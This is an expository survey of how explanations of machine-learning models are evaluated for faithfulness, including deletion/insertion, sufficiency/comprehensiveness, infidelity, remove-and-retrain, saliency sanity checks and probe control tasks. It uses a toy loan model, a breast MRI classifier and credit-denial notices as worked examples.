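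They rate four common families of methods, and none meets all three standards. Probes come closest, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two standards. Attention weights fail all three. SAEs fail on reproducibility, and Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model. These ratings are judgements, and it is a bit odd to rate whole families on falsifiability, which is a property of individual claims. For example, "Deleting the word with the most attention will change the answer" is a falsifiable claim about attention weights, and it may well be false.

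### A neuron for "doctor" or for "male"

Lee and colleagues illustrate their standards with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but the Spanish one has to, and the model used the masculine. Lee and colleagues want to test the claim that it did so because the sentence was about a doctor.

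Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. Researchers then find a neuron whose activity makes the model choose the masculine form. It is active for every doctor in the data, so they might label it "doctor" and conclude that the model infers gender from profession. But it is also active for every man, so "male" fits equally well, and on that reading the neuron merely passes on the person's gender. More examples of the same kind can't settle the matter. The researchers need sentences on which the two labels predict different things:

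| Person in the sentence | If the neuron means "doctor" | If the neuron means "male" |
|---|---|---|
| male doctor | active | active |
| female doctor | active | inactive |
| male nurse | inactive | active |

If the neuron is active in all three cases, neither label is right, and "doctor or male" would fit better.

Lee and colleagues are not quite consistent about which standard decides between the two labels. They first require a reproducible interpretation to hold outside the training data, which would eliminate at least one label. Later they call both labels reproducible and say that only their predictions about new cases can decide between them. Either way, an evaluator needs the second and third rows of the table.

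Even if the "male" label cleared the neuron of bias, the model could still be biased. The original sentence never mentions a man, so if a "male" neuron is active, something earlier in the network must have supplied the gender. The source could be the word "doctor" or, as Lee and colleagues suggest, a default to the masculine when gender is unknown. A researcher could test this by having the model translate the same sentence with other professions. If the masculine appears for doctors but not for nurses, the model is using the profession, whatever the neuron means.

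### Do simplicity and unity indicate truth?

Sometimes two explanations pass every test that anyone has run, and the evidence doesn't single out one of them, which researchers call a lack of identifiability. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the philosophy of science to choose between competing explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the study of causal processes inside networks. An explanation must first describe the model itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace a causal chain and make testable predictions. Among explanations that meet these conditions, they prefer those with more "explanatory virtues", by which they mean properties that reliably indicate truth.

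They give most of the virtues a mathematical definition. Let E be an explanation and x the observations it was made to fit.

- Accuracy is P(x | E), the probability that the observations would occur if E were true.
- Fruitfulness is the same probability for observations that nobody had when they made E.
- Unification is the expected value of log [P(x | E) / ∏ P(xᵢ | E)]. It is high when E ties observations together and doesn't just predict each one separately.
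- Simplicity has three candidate measures: the number of things E posits, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it.
- E is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log P(x | E) − k(E), where k is a measure of complexity. Any small edit then makes E fit worse or adds complexity that the improvement in fit doesn't justify.

The loan model illustrates the last one. Suppose an explanation gives 99% probability to whichever decision it predicts, and the bank has one record for each of the eight types of applicant. "Approved if income is high or the postcode is favoured" gets all eight right, so its log-probability is about −0.1 bits. Without the postcode, it gets two wrong and its log-probability drops to about −13.4 bits, so the postcode is worth including if it adds fewer than about 13 bits of complexity. Adding "unless the applicant is over 120 years old"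 would make the rule more complex without raising its log-probability.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe these virtues are evidence of truth, although they mostly refer readers to the philosophers Schindler and Swinburne for the argument. The usual case for simplicity is that an explanation with many adjustable parts can fit almost any data, so a good fit is weak evidence that it is true. A simple explanation would probably have fit the data badly if it were wrong. Unity helps for a similar reason, because an explanation that covers many tasks has more chances to fail.

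This is a decent argument for taking a simple explanation's successes seriously, but it gives no reason to expect a trained network to work simply. Carrying the 1 is a simple procedure that covers every sum, but Claude didn't use it to add 36 and 59. Virtues can also fail to separate a true explanation from a false one. When home ownership and favoured postcodes coincide, the false homeowner rule for the loan model is about as short as the correct one and fits just as well. Only the requirement that an explanation refer to real things inside the model rules it out.

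Simplicity is also hard to measure. Researchers usually judge an SAE's simplicity by how few features are active at once. Ayonrinde and colleagues earlier tried description length instead, which gave them a principled way to choose the SAE's size. The choice of measure can therefore change which explanation counts as simpler, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the right choice an open question.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that simplicity can make one explanation preferable to another, but that something is an explanation because it accurately maps onto the world, which a complicated explanation can also do. Fruitfulness, or predicting new cases correctly, is better evidence of accuracy than simplicity is, because a false explanation is likely to fail on new cases. Simplicity therefore seems most useful for choosing between explanations that have already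 predicted new cases correctly.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs, a method that uses simplicity for more than breaking ties between explanations. Researchers use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. A faithful explanation gives a higher bound and a shorter proof, so a simple but false one should do badly. Nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds this way for much larger models.

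### Purposes that may not need an explanation

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and that they overlook other means when they treat it as the goal. For example, a regulator who suspects the loan model of favouring certain postcodes can compare approval rates without knowing anything about the formula. The comparison would show that, among low-income applicants, the model approves everyone in a favoured postcode and nobody elsewhere.

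Krishnan also doubts that describing a network's causal process would justify its output. She compares this to a person who, asked for the reason behind an answer, describes how their neurons are firing (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary of her paper). But she says she has not made a "decisive case" for abandoning the concepts.

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) replies that even someone who cares only about good outcomes has reason to want explanations, because people who use an accurate model can still make wrong decisions. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with advice from an AI that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their first answer when the AI disagreed. Buijsman adds that people who accept the facts behind a decision but dispute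 the reasoning need to know what the reasoning was.

The hotel experiment shows that accuracy isn't enough, but it doesn't show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman concedes that common kinds of explanation, such as feature attributions, have brought little or no improvement in decisions in studies. He replies that these methods fail to make models understandable, since participants who see the explanations are no better at predicting what the model will do. In a few studies, explanations designed to make the AI's answer easier to check did improve decisions.

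Buijsman's position is fairly close to Krishnan's. On his view, people must be able to explain the final decision, and a human decision-maker can sometimes do that without explaining the opaque system that assisted. Erasmus and colleagues argue more modestly that the existence of other solutions is no reason to give up on defining interpretability. Krishnan's question is still worth asking before any test, because a table of outcomes is sometimes enough. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her needs more than that, and in some places she has a legal right to the reason.

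### Rewriting "the model looks at income"

Suppose a bank's loan officers want to tell applicants they turn down what would have changed the decision, and someone offers them the explanation "the model looks at income". An evaluator can turn that explanation into a testable claim in four steps.

1. Write down who will use the explanation and for what. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, provide a template that also asks for the method's assumptions and whether its explanations are causal.
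2. Name the inputs covered. Here they might be all applicants, or only those outside favoured postcodes.
3. Name a change and predict its effect, including its size and what stays fixed.
4. Name the result that would refute the claim, before running the test.

The original sentence could lead to any of the following claims. For the average, all eight types of applicant are equally common.

| Claim | Refuting result | Outcome for the loan model |
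|---|---|---|
| Income is one of the inputs to the formula | The formula doesn't contain income | Survives |
| Changing income from low to high, with all else fixed, raises the score by 0.3 on average | A different average | Survives, though no applicant's score changes by 0.3 |
| For every applicant, the same change turns a refusal into an approval | One applicant whose decision stays the same | Refuted by any applicant in a favoured postcode |
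| For every applicant outside favoured postcodes, the same change raises the score by 0.6 and turns a refusal into an approval | One such applicant with a different result | Survives |

Only the last claim is both true and useful to the loan officers. The first two are also true, but applicants couldn't use them to find out whether a higher income would have helped in their own case.

All four claims concern inputs and outputs. Someone who also thinks that a particular neuron carries the information about income has to predict what happens when a researcher changes that neuron's activity.

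One exception in thousands of cases probably isn't enough to reject a claim about a large model, so the evaluator needs a tolerance, such as 95 correct predictions out of 100 new applicants. They should set it before the test, because choosing it afterwards would let them make almost any claim pass.

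## Changing the input to see whether the explanation predicts the model

An evaluator could test most of those claims about income by changing one fact about an applicant and watching the score. The most common tests of faithfulness do this on a larger scale. The evaluator alters many inputs, runs the model on each and checks whether the outputs are what one would expect if the explanation were right. (Other tests alter the network's internal parts or randomise its weights.)

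Most examples here use the applicant with a high income, a favoured postcode and long employment, whom the loan model scores at 0.9. Removing a fact means marking it as absent, so removing "high income" gives her a low income.

### Agreement between surrogate and model

The simplest test of a surrogate, which Gilpin and colleagues suggested, counts how often the surrogate g matches the original model f:

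agreement = (inputs on which f and g give the same decision) / (all inputs tested)

Another measure averages the squared gap between the model's score and the score the explanation predicts, (f(z) − g(z))², over altered copies z of the input. Copies closer to the original input often get more weight, as in LIME.

These can give very different results. The weighted sum that best fits all eight types of applicant is

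g = 0.35 + 0.3 × (high income) + 0.3 × (favoured postcode) + 0.1 × (long employment).

It makes the same decision as the loan model for all eight, so its agreement is 100%, but each of its scores is off by 0.15. Its 0.3 for income is again an average that doesn't hold for any applicant.

The result also depends on which copies the evaluator makes. If each copy changes only one fact about our applicant, the best fit is 0.8 + 0.1 × (long employment), which matches every copy exactly and gives income no weight. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count the choice of neighbourhood among the assumptions that determine an attribution, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

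### Deletion and insertion

Evaluators usually test a saliency map by checking how it ranks the parts of the input by importance. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two such tests. In the deletion test, the evaluator starts with the most important part and replaces one part after another with something meant to be empty, such as black pixels, until none are left. They record the model's score after each replacement. If the ranking is right, the score should fall early. The insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the parts in the same order, so the score should rise early.

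For an input x with d parts, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, define the two results as

deletion = Σᵢ f(x with its top i parts replaced),

insertion = Σᵢ f(x with everything except its top i parts replaced),

where i runs from 1 to d. Low deletion and high insertion count as good. For our applicant they come out as follows.

| Order of importance | Deletion | Insertion |
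|---|---|---|
| income, postcode, employment | 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4 | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.5 |
| income, employment, postcode | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.9 | 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.6 |
| employment, income, postcode | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.8 | 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.1 |

Swapping income and postcode makes no difference, so these rows cover all six orders. The order with the best insertion result has the worst deletion result. In deletion, the score falls sharply only when income and postcode have both been removed, so listing them together improves the result. In insertion, postcode adds nothing once income has been restored, so putting employment between them improves the result.

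Similarly, for images, sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion, according to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022). The paper recommends deletion because that test starts from the real image, while insertion starts from a black one. This is reasonable, though the paper's own attribution method is one that does best on deletion.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

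Some explanations only name the important parts and don't rank them. For these, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, define two measures. If r is the set of words that an explanation names and m is the model's probability for the class it originally predicted, then

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone),

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r).

Sufficiency measures how much the model's confidence drops when it is given only the words named in the explanation. Despite the name, a low score is good, because it suggests those words are enough for the prediction. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when those words are removed. Here a high score is good, because it suggests the prediction depends on them.

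| Explanation | Score with only these facts | Sufficiency | Score without these facts | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| employment | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| income and postcode | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Income does better than employment on sufficiency and worse on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because her high income is enough to produce almost the whole score, but removing it doesn't lower the score when her postcode makes up for it. An explanation that names both her income and her postcode does well on both tests.

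Naming all three facts would score even better, with a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.7, but readers learn very little from an explanation that lists everything. DeYoung and colleagues therefore control for length. For methods that score every word, they take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They also report results for words ranked in random order, because the scores depend on the model and are hard to interpret alone.

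The two measures also disagreed in the paper's experiments, which compared attention weights with gradients, a measure of how much the output responds to a tiny change in each word. Gradients had better comprehensiveness on all seven datasets but worse sufficiency on five. LIME did well on both measures on most datasets. In a test of plausibility, attention weights agreed better than gradients on most datasets with the words that people had marked.

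DeYoung and colleagues called how to measure faithfulness an open question and said these two metrics might not be the best. Later users have sometimes been less cautious. *CID* (2025), which introduces an attribution method and tests it on health records, calls the pair a "robust framework". Sun still used both on language models in 2026, but masked words instead of deleting them and compared log probabilities.

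### Infidelity

The tests so far ignore the size of an attribution, apart from its place in the order. Yeh and colleagues test the sizes as well in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). Let φ be the list of attributions and I the amounts that the evaluator subtracts from the inputs. Then

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

Here φ·I is the drop in score that the attributions predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so lower is better. The evaluator chooses the distribution of I.

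That choice can decide which explanation scores better. Suppose one explanation of our applicant's score gives income, postcode and employment attributions of 0, 0 and 0.1, and another gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. If the evaluator removes one fact at a time, the first explanation has an infidelity of 0 and the second 0.06. If the evaluator removes every possible combination equally often, the infidelities are 0.103 and 0.051. The first explanation fails to predict the large drop in score when income and postcode are removed together, and removing single facts doesn't reveal this error.

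### Remove and retrain

All these tests assume that the score falls because the model has lost information. That assumption is safe for the loan model, because applicants with low incomes are ordinary. But a photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so a network's output may change just because the image is unfamiliar.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this problem is. They replaced 90% of each test image's pixels, chosen at random, with the average colour, and a ResNet's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on images damaged in the same way, and those reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the images, so the first network's accuracy must have fallen largely because the damaged images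 were unlike those it was trained on.

Their answer, remove-and-retrain, builds on this experiment:

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of the pixels, from 10% up to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop counts in the method's favour.

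The first test used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative, and a ranking that deliberately put those four last. Removing inputs in ranked order without retraining the model made accuracy fall quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones started to be removed.

On three large image datasets, plain gradients and two other common methods did no better than a random ranking or an edge-finding filter that doesn't use the model. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which each combine 15 noisy versions of a map, did much better than either baseline.

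The evaluator wanted to learn which pixels the original network used, but because of the retraining, step 4 measures how well a different network performs without those pixels. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the result reveals more about the important features of the dataset than about one particular model.

Suppose, as before, that home ownership and favoured postcodes always coincided, but that the loan model now received both and ignored home ownership. If the evaluator removed the postcode and retrained, the new model could make the same decisions from home ownership. Accuracy wouldn't drop, so the postcode would look unimportant even though the original model relied on it. Hooker and colleagues recognise that the retrained model is a different one, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is removed. They advise hiding inputs that the original model is known to ignore,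 but in a large network, usually nobody knows which inputs those are. A large drop in accuracy after retraining is therefore better evidence than no drop.

Even a large drop may partly reflect the shape of the map. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished maps without using the model or the data. This processing can't add information about the model, but it often improved the maps' results. They traced the improvement to blurriness and found the same pattern in ROAD, a later variant of the test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a small example in which smoothing one method's maps brought it level with two methods that had been slightly ahead.

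This is probably because a blurry map removes whole regions, while a speckled one leaves neighbouring pixels that a new network can use to infer what is missing. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best-performing methods seemed to remove whole objects, so the shape of the maps may explain part of those methods' advantage.

### What to put in place of the missing part

An evaluator who doesn't retrain the model needs a replacement value that removes information without making the input strange. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three meanings of "absent". The evaluator can use a fixed value, such as zero, draw a value at random from other cases, or draw one only from cases that match the rest of the input. Setting our applicant's employment to short lowers her score by 0.1, but if half of all applicants have long employment, giving her a random applicant's employment lowers it by only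 0.05 on average. The third option produces the most realistic inputs but may not remove the information. If applicants with the same home ownership always have the same postcode, a replacement postcode that matches her home ownership will be the one she already has.

Picard and colleagues tested how much the replacement value matters for images by computing deletion and insertion scores for 14,000 explanations of a ResNet's predictions. They used 11 replacement values, including zero, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of attribution methods by deletion score changed substantially with the replacement value, so someone could look for a value that favoured a particular method.

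They show that the problem exists even for a model that just adds up weighted inputs. If zero replaces an input, the best order for deletion depends on each input's weight times its value. If the evaluator adds random noise between 0 and 1 instead, the best order depends on the weights alone. Take the model A + 3B with both inputs at 2, which gives a score of 8. Replacing B with zero lowers the score to 2, and replacing A lowers it only to 6, so B should come first. Adding noise to B raises the score to 9.5 on average, and adding it to A raises it to 8.5. Since lower is better, A should now come first. (Picard and colleagues say that the largest weights should come first under noise, which seems to be a sign error, but their point that the two replacements call for different orders still holds.)

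The insertion ranking was much steadier, but not for a good reason. Judging by the network's internal activity, about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, so the test mostly measured how the network handles such images. Most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, a remedy Blücher and colleagues had proposed, didn't produce stable rankings either.

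None of the existing replacement values both removed information well and kept the images normal. An image-generating model that fills the gap with something realistic can leave the information in place. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, for example, the generator may replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead computed an image meant to bring the activity feeding a network's last layer as close to zero as possible, and used it as the replacement. It offered a better compromise than the others, but the computation is not guaranteed to find the best image and must be repeated for each network.

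### A breast MRI classifier

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, met the same problem in a medical setting. They tested seven saliency methods on a network that classifies breast scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The network was a transformer, which divides each image into patches and uses attention to combine them. They could therefore try attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the calculation instead of painting over it. The table gives deletion results for a random order and three of the methods, where lower is better.

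| Order from | Black patches | Scan's darkest value | White patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

No method was clearly better than random with black patches, and HiResCAM was slightly worse, but all three did much better than random with attention masking. An evaluator who tried only black patches might have concluded that the maps were worthless.

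Poolpol and colleagues blame the brightness of the black patches, which was far outside the range of real scans. That is probably only part of the reason, because the white patches were equally extreme and still separated the best methods from random. They also say that rankings depended strongly on the replacement, but the same two methods came top under all four. The replacement affected the methods' scores much more than which ones came top. They prefer attention masking as the most principled option. It avoids painted patches, but a wider gap between methods doesn't by itself show that a test is more accurate.

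The study also found that methods producing a separate map for each diagnosis have an advantage over methods producing one map for the whole scan when the test tracks confidence in one diagnosis. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses, its deletion result worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 of a simple attention map. They also changed how the averaged version handled negative values, so the averaging may not have caused all of the decline.

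The evidence comes from one task and 116 test scans, and the network was right only 57% of the time. An explanation can be faithful even when the classifier is weak, but the methods might rank differently on another network.

### Three choices behind every test

Some of the reversals in the loan model are not caused by strange inputs, so better replacement values would not make the tests agree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a model with four inputs for which a different explanation scores best on each of three measures: infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model's score is 20 with all four inputs, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two inputs with the highest attributions.

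| Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation matches the four single drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. But its top two inputs alone produce a score of only 1, so it has the worst sufficiency. The model isn't especially odd, since adding an input never lowers the score.

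Shanklin and colleagues explain the disagreement by writing eight tests in one form:

faithfulness = 𝒜 over ω of ℓ(ω).

Every test must specify which comparisons ω to make between the original input and altered ones, how ℓ scores each comparison, and how 𝒜 combines the scores.

| Test | Altered inputs | Score for one comparison | How the scores combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes | squared gap between predicted and actual drop (less is better) | average |
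| Comprehensiveness | the input without the named parts | size of the drop | only one comparison |
| Sufficiency | the named parts alone | size of the drop (less is better) | only one comparison |
| Insertion | the top parts alone, for many numbers of parts | the model's score | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of parts removed, all of one size | actual drop, paired with the sum of the attributions | correlation |

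Remove-and-retrain doesn't fit this form because it changes the model.

They think these differences come from measuring different quantities, not from errors in measuring one. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, but a list of important words is ambiguous. It could mean that the words are enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on them. "Approved because of high income" is nearly right about our applicant on the first reading and wrong on the second. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the evaluator should choose the test that matches the claim people will use the explanation to make.

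### Notices of credit denial

This test has been tried on a real case, the "principal reasons" that a lender in the United States must give an applicant when it denies credit. The official interpretation of Regulation B requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed a way to choose which reasons to give a denied applicant when a machine-learning model makes the decision, and the bank has applied for a patent on it. The method groups related inputs into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history. Starting from an approved applicant's profile, it switches the factors one by one to the denied applicant's values and records how much each switch changes the predicted risk. It averages each factor's effect over every possible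 order of switching to get its Shapley value, then names the factors with the largest values.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing the notice that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation. They then ask whether the law and its purposes support the choices made in defining that score.

A notice explains why the lender denied an application instead of approving it, so the reference profile should represent someone who was approved. One of the regulation's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Notices are also meant to show people where they fell short, and comparing them with a borderline approval does this better than comparing them with an outstanding one. The bank's procedure allows a borderline reference, although its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every input.

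The Shapley calculation is harder to justify when factors act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the risk measure by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice that gives two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the risk measure by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

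Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases. They also leave to future work how to score and combine the comparisons in the bank's procedure.

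### Can the context settle it?

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025), whom Shanklin and colleagues quote, took a harsher view of the same disagreements, judging that some of the metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". By contrast, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepFaith* that one explanation can be the best on ten metrics at once. Their proof assumes that there are attributions whose sums track the effect of removing any set of inputs as well as possible. No such attributions exist for our applicant in the loan model, because the best order for deletion is never the best for insertion. They also trained a network to produce explanations that do well on such metrics. It had the best overall results in their comparison, but if the metrics are faulty, training on them will reproduce the faults.

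Shanklin and colleagues are probably right about sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The two test different claims, so a conflict between them doesn't show that either is unreliable. The intended use can often determine which claim matters. Sufficiency is the wrong test for a loan officer who wants to know whether a lower income would have changed a decision.

Context helps much less with the failures on images. An evaluator who has decided to test whether a diagnosis depends on a patch of a scan still has to find out whether the model's confidence fell because the tissue was missing or because a black square replaced it. This is a measurement problem, so the complaint about reliability still applies. Credit is easier because an approved applicant is a real alternative to a denied one, whereas nobody knows what a scan without one of its patches should look like.

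Even for credit, the context determined which reference profile to use but not how to treat joint effects. A lender could therefore pick whichever test made its notices look most faithful. Requiring the lender to name and justify its test before seeing the results would make this harder, though a regulator would still have to judge the justification.

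## Running the method on a model with nothing to find

Evaluators can check an explanation method by applying the whole method to a model that can't contain the claimed finding and seeing whether the method still produces it. This is a negative control, and the comparison model is a null model. Chemists check an instrument in the same way by running it on pure water. If it detects lead, they stop trusting its other readings.

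Suppose the bank's software explains each approval by naming the first item on the application form that counts in the applicant's favour. Income comes first on the form, so for our applicant with the score of 0.9 it gives "high income", which does well on sufficiency. But the software would give the same explanation if the bank replaced the loan model with one that tosses a coin. Running the software once on the coin-tossing model would reveal that its explanations don't depend on the model.

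### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of this kind. The first randomises a network's weights:

1. Draw the saliency map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and draw the map again.
3. Work back towards the input, one layer or block at a time, until every weight is random.
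4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map of what the trained network learned should change a great deal when the evaluator randomises the weights. In a variant of this test, the evaluator randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained.

In the second test, the evaluator shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of them right. The network can do this only by memorising the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The evaluator then compares the new network's maps with those of a normally trained network. If the map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map couldn't have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

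Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which works from the activity in a late layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed however many layers had random weights. A combination of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM also failed.

Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient × input, gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of an image classifier had been randomised. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the plus and minus signs of the scores, which mark evidence for and against the bird, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. The outline remains visible because both methods multiply by the input. In pictures of handwritten digits, the background is zero, so the product is zero there whatever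 the weights are, and the map traces the digit.

An edge detector, which uses no model, also produces maps very similar to those of guided backpropagation. Even a network with one random layer can produce maps that trace edges, because the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes where the image changes.

A method that fails these tests can't help with work that depends on what the model learned, such as debugging. Passing means much less, because a method that returned new random noise each time would also pass.

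### Objections to the saliency tests

Critics have since shown that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network should respond to it, and a random one probably will too, so accurate maps of the two networks could look alike.

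Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the right map differs from what an untrained network would respond to. In one, each image contained two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Maps of the trained network highlighted the espresso, while maps of a random network highlighted both objects. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed. Yona and Greenfeld compared the maps by eye, which is weak evidence in a debate that began with warnings about visual comparison. Still, the espresso result is hard to reconcile with the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the model. They also point out that the revised test gives no reason to prefer either method if both pass it.

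Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test measures similarity. One common measure, SSIM, compares two maps A and B patch by patch, and part of its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If one map is pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole fraction. Noise therefore gets almost the best possible result. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they did so well.

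They also object to the order of randomisation, because starting at the output leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing later in the network can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs stayed correlated with the originals. A faithful map should therefore have stayed similar too, and that similarity would have counted against the method.

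They set out to explain why guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did badly on the weight test but beat plain gradients when evaluators blurred the regions that each map rated highest. They acknowledge that the blurring test has its own problem with replacement values, and several of them helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, but their mathematical points hold regardless. However, the objection about order doesn't apply to the last step, when every weight is random, so only the objection about the task can explain why guided backpropagation's maps still looked the same.

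Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test to decide whether an explanation depends on the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest comparing only the parts of the image to which the intact layers respond, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. Both changes would have to be adapted to each type of network, so the test would lose much of its simplicity.

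Researchers still conclude too much when a method passes the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier using two measures of correlation, one of which showed more similarity than the other. It concluded from the low similarity that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the test shows only that the regions depend on the weights.

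### Control tasks for probes

A probe needs a different control, because it does some learning of its own. If a probe can read parts of speech from a language model's activity, the model may represent grammar, or the probe may simply have memorised which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separate the two by keeping the real model and making the property meaningless. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. Since the tags are arbitrary, the probe can only learn them word by word. Then

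selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tried this on ELMo, an early language model, with 45 part-of-speech tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn nearly any tags, so we learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe of that kind was slightly more accurate on the random version than on the real one.

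Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to tell apart in the first layer, and that this helps a probe memorise.

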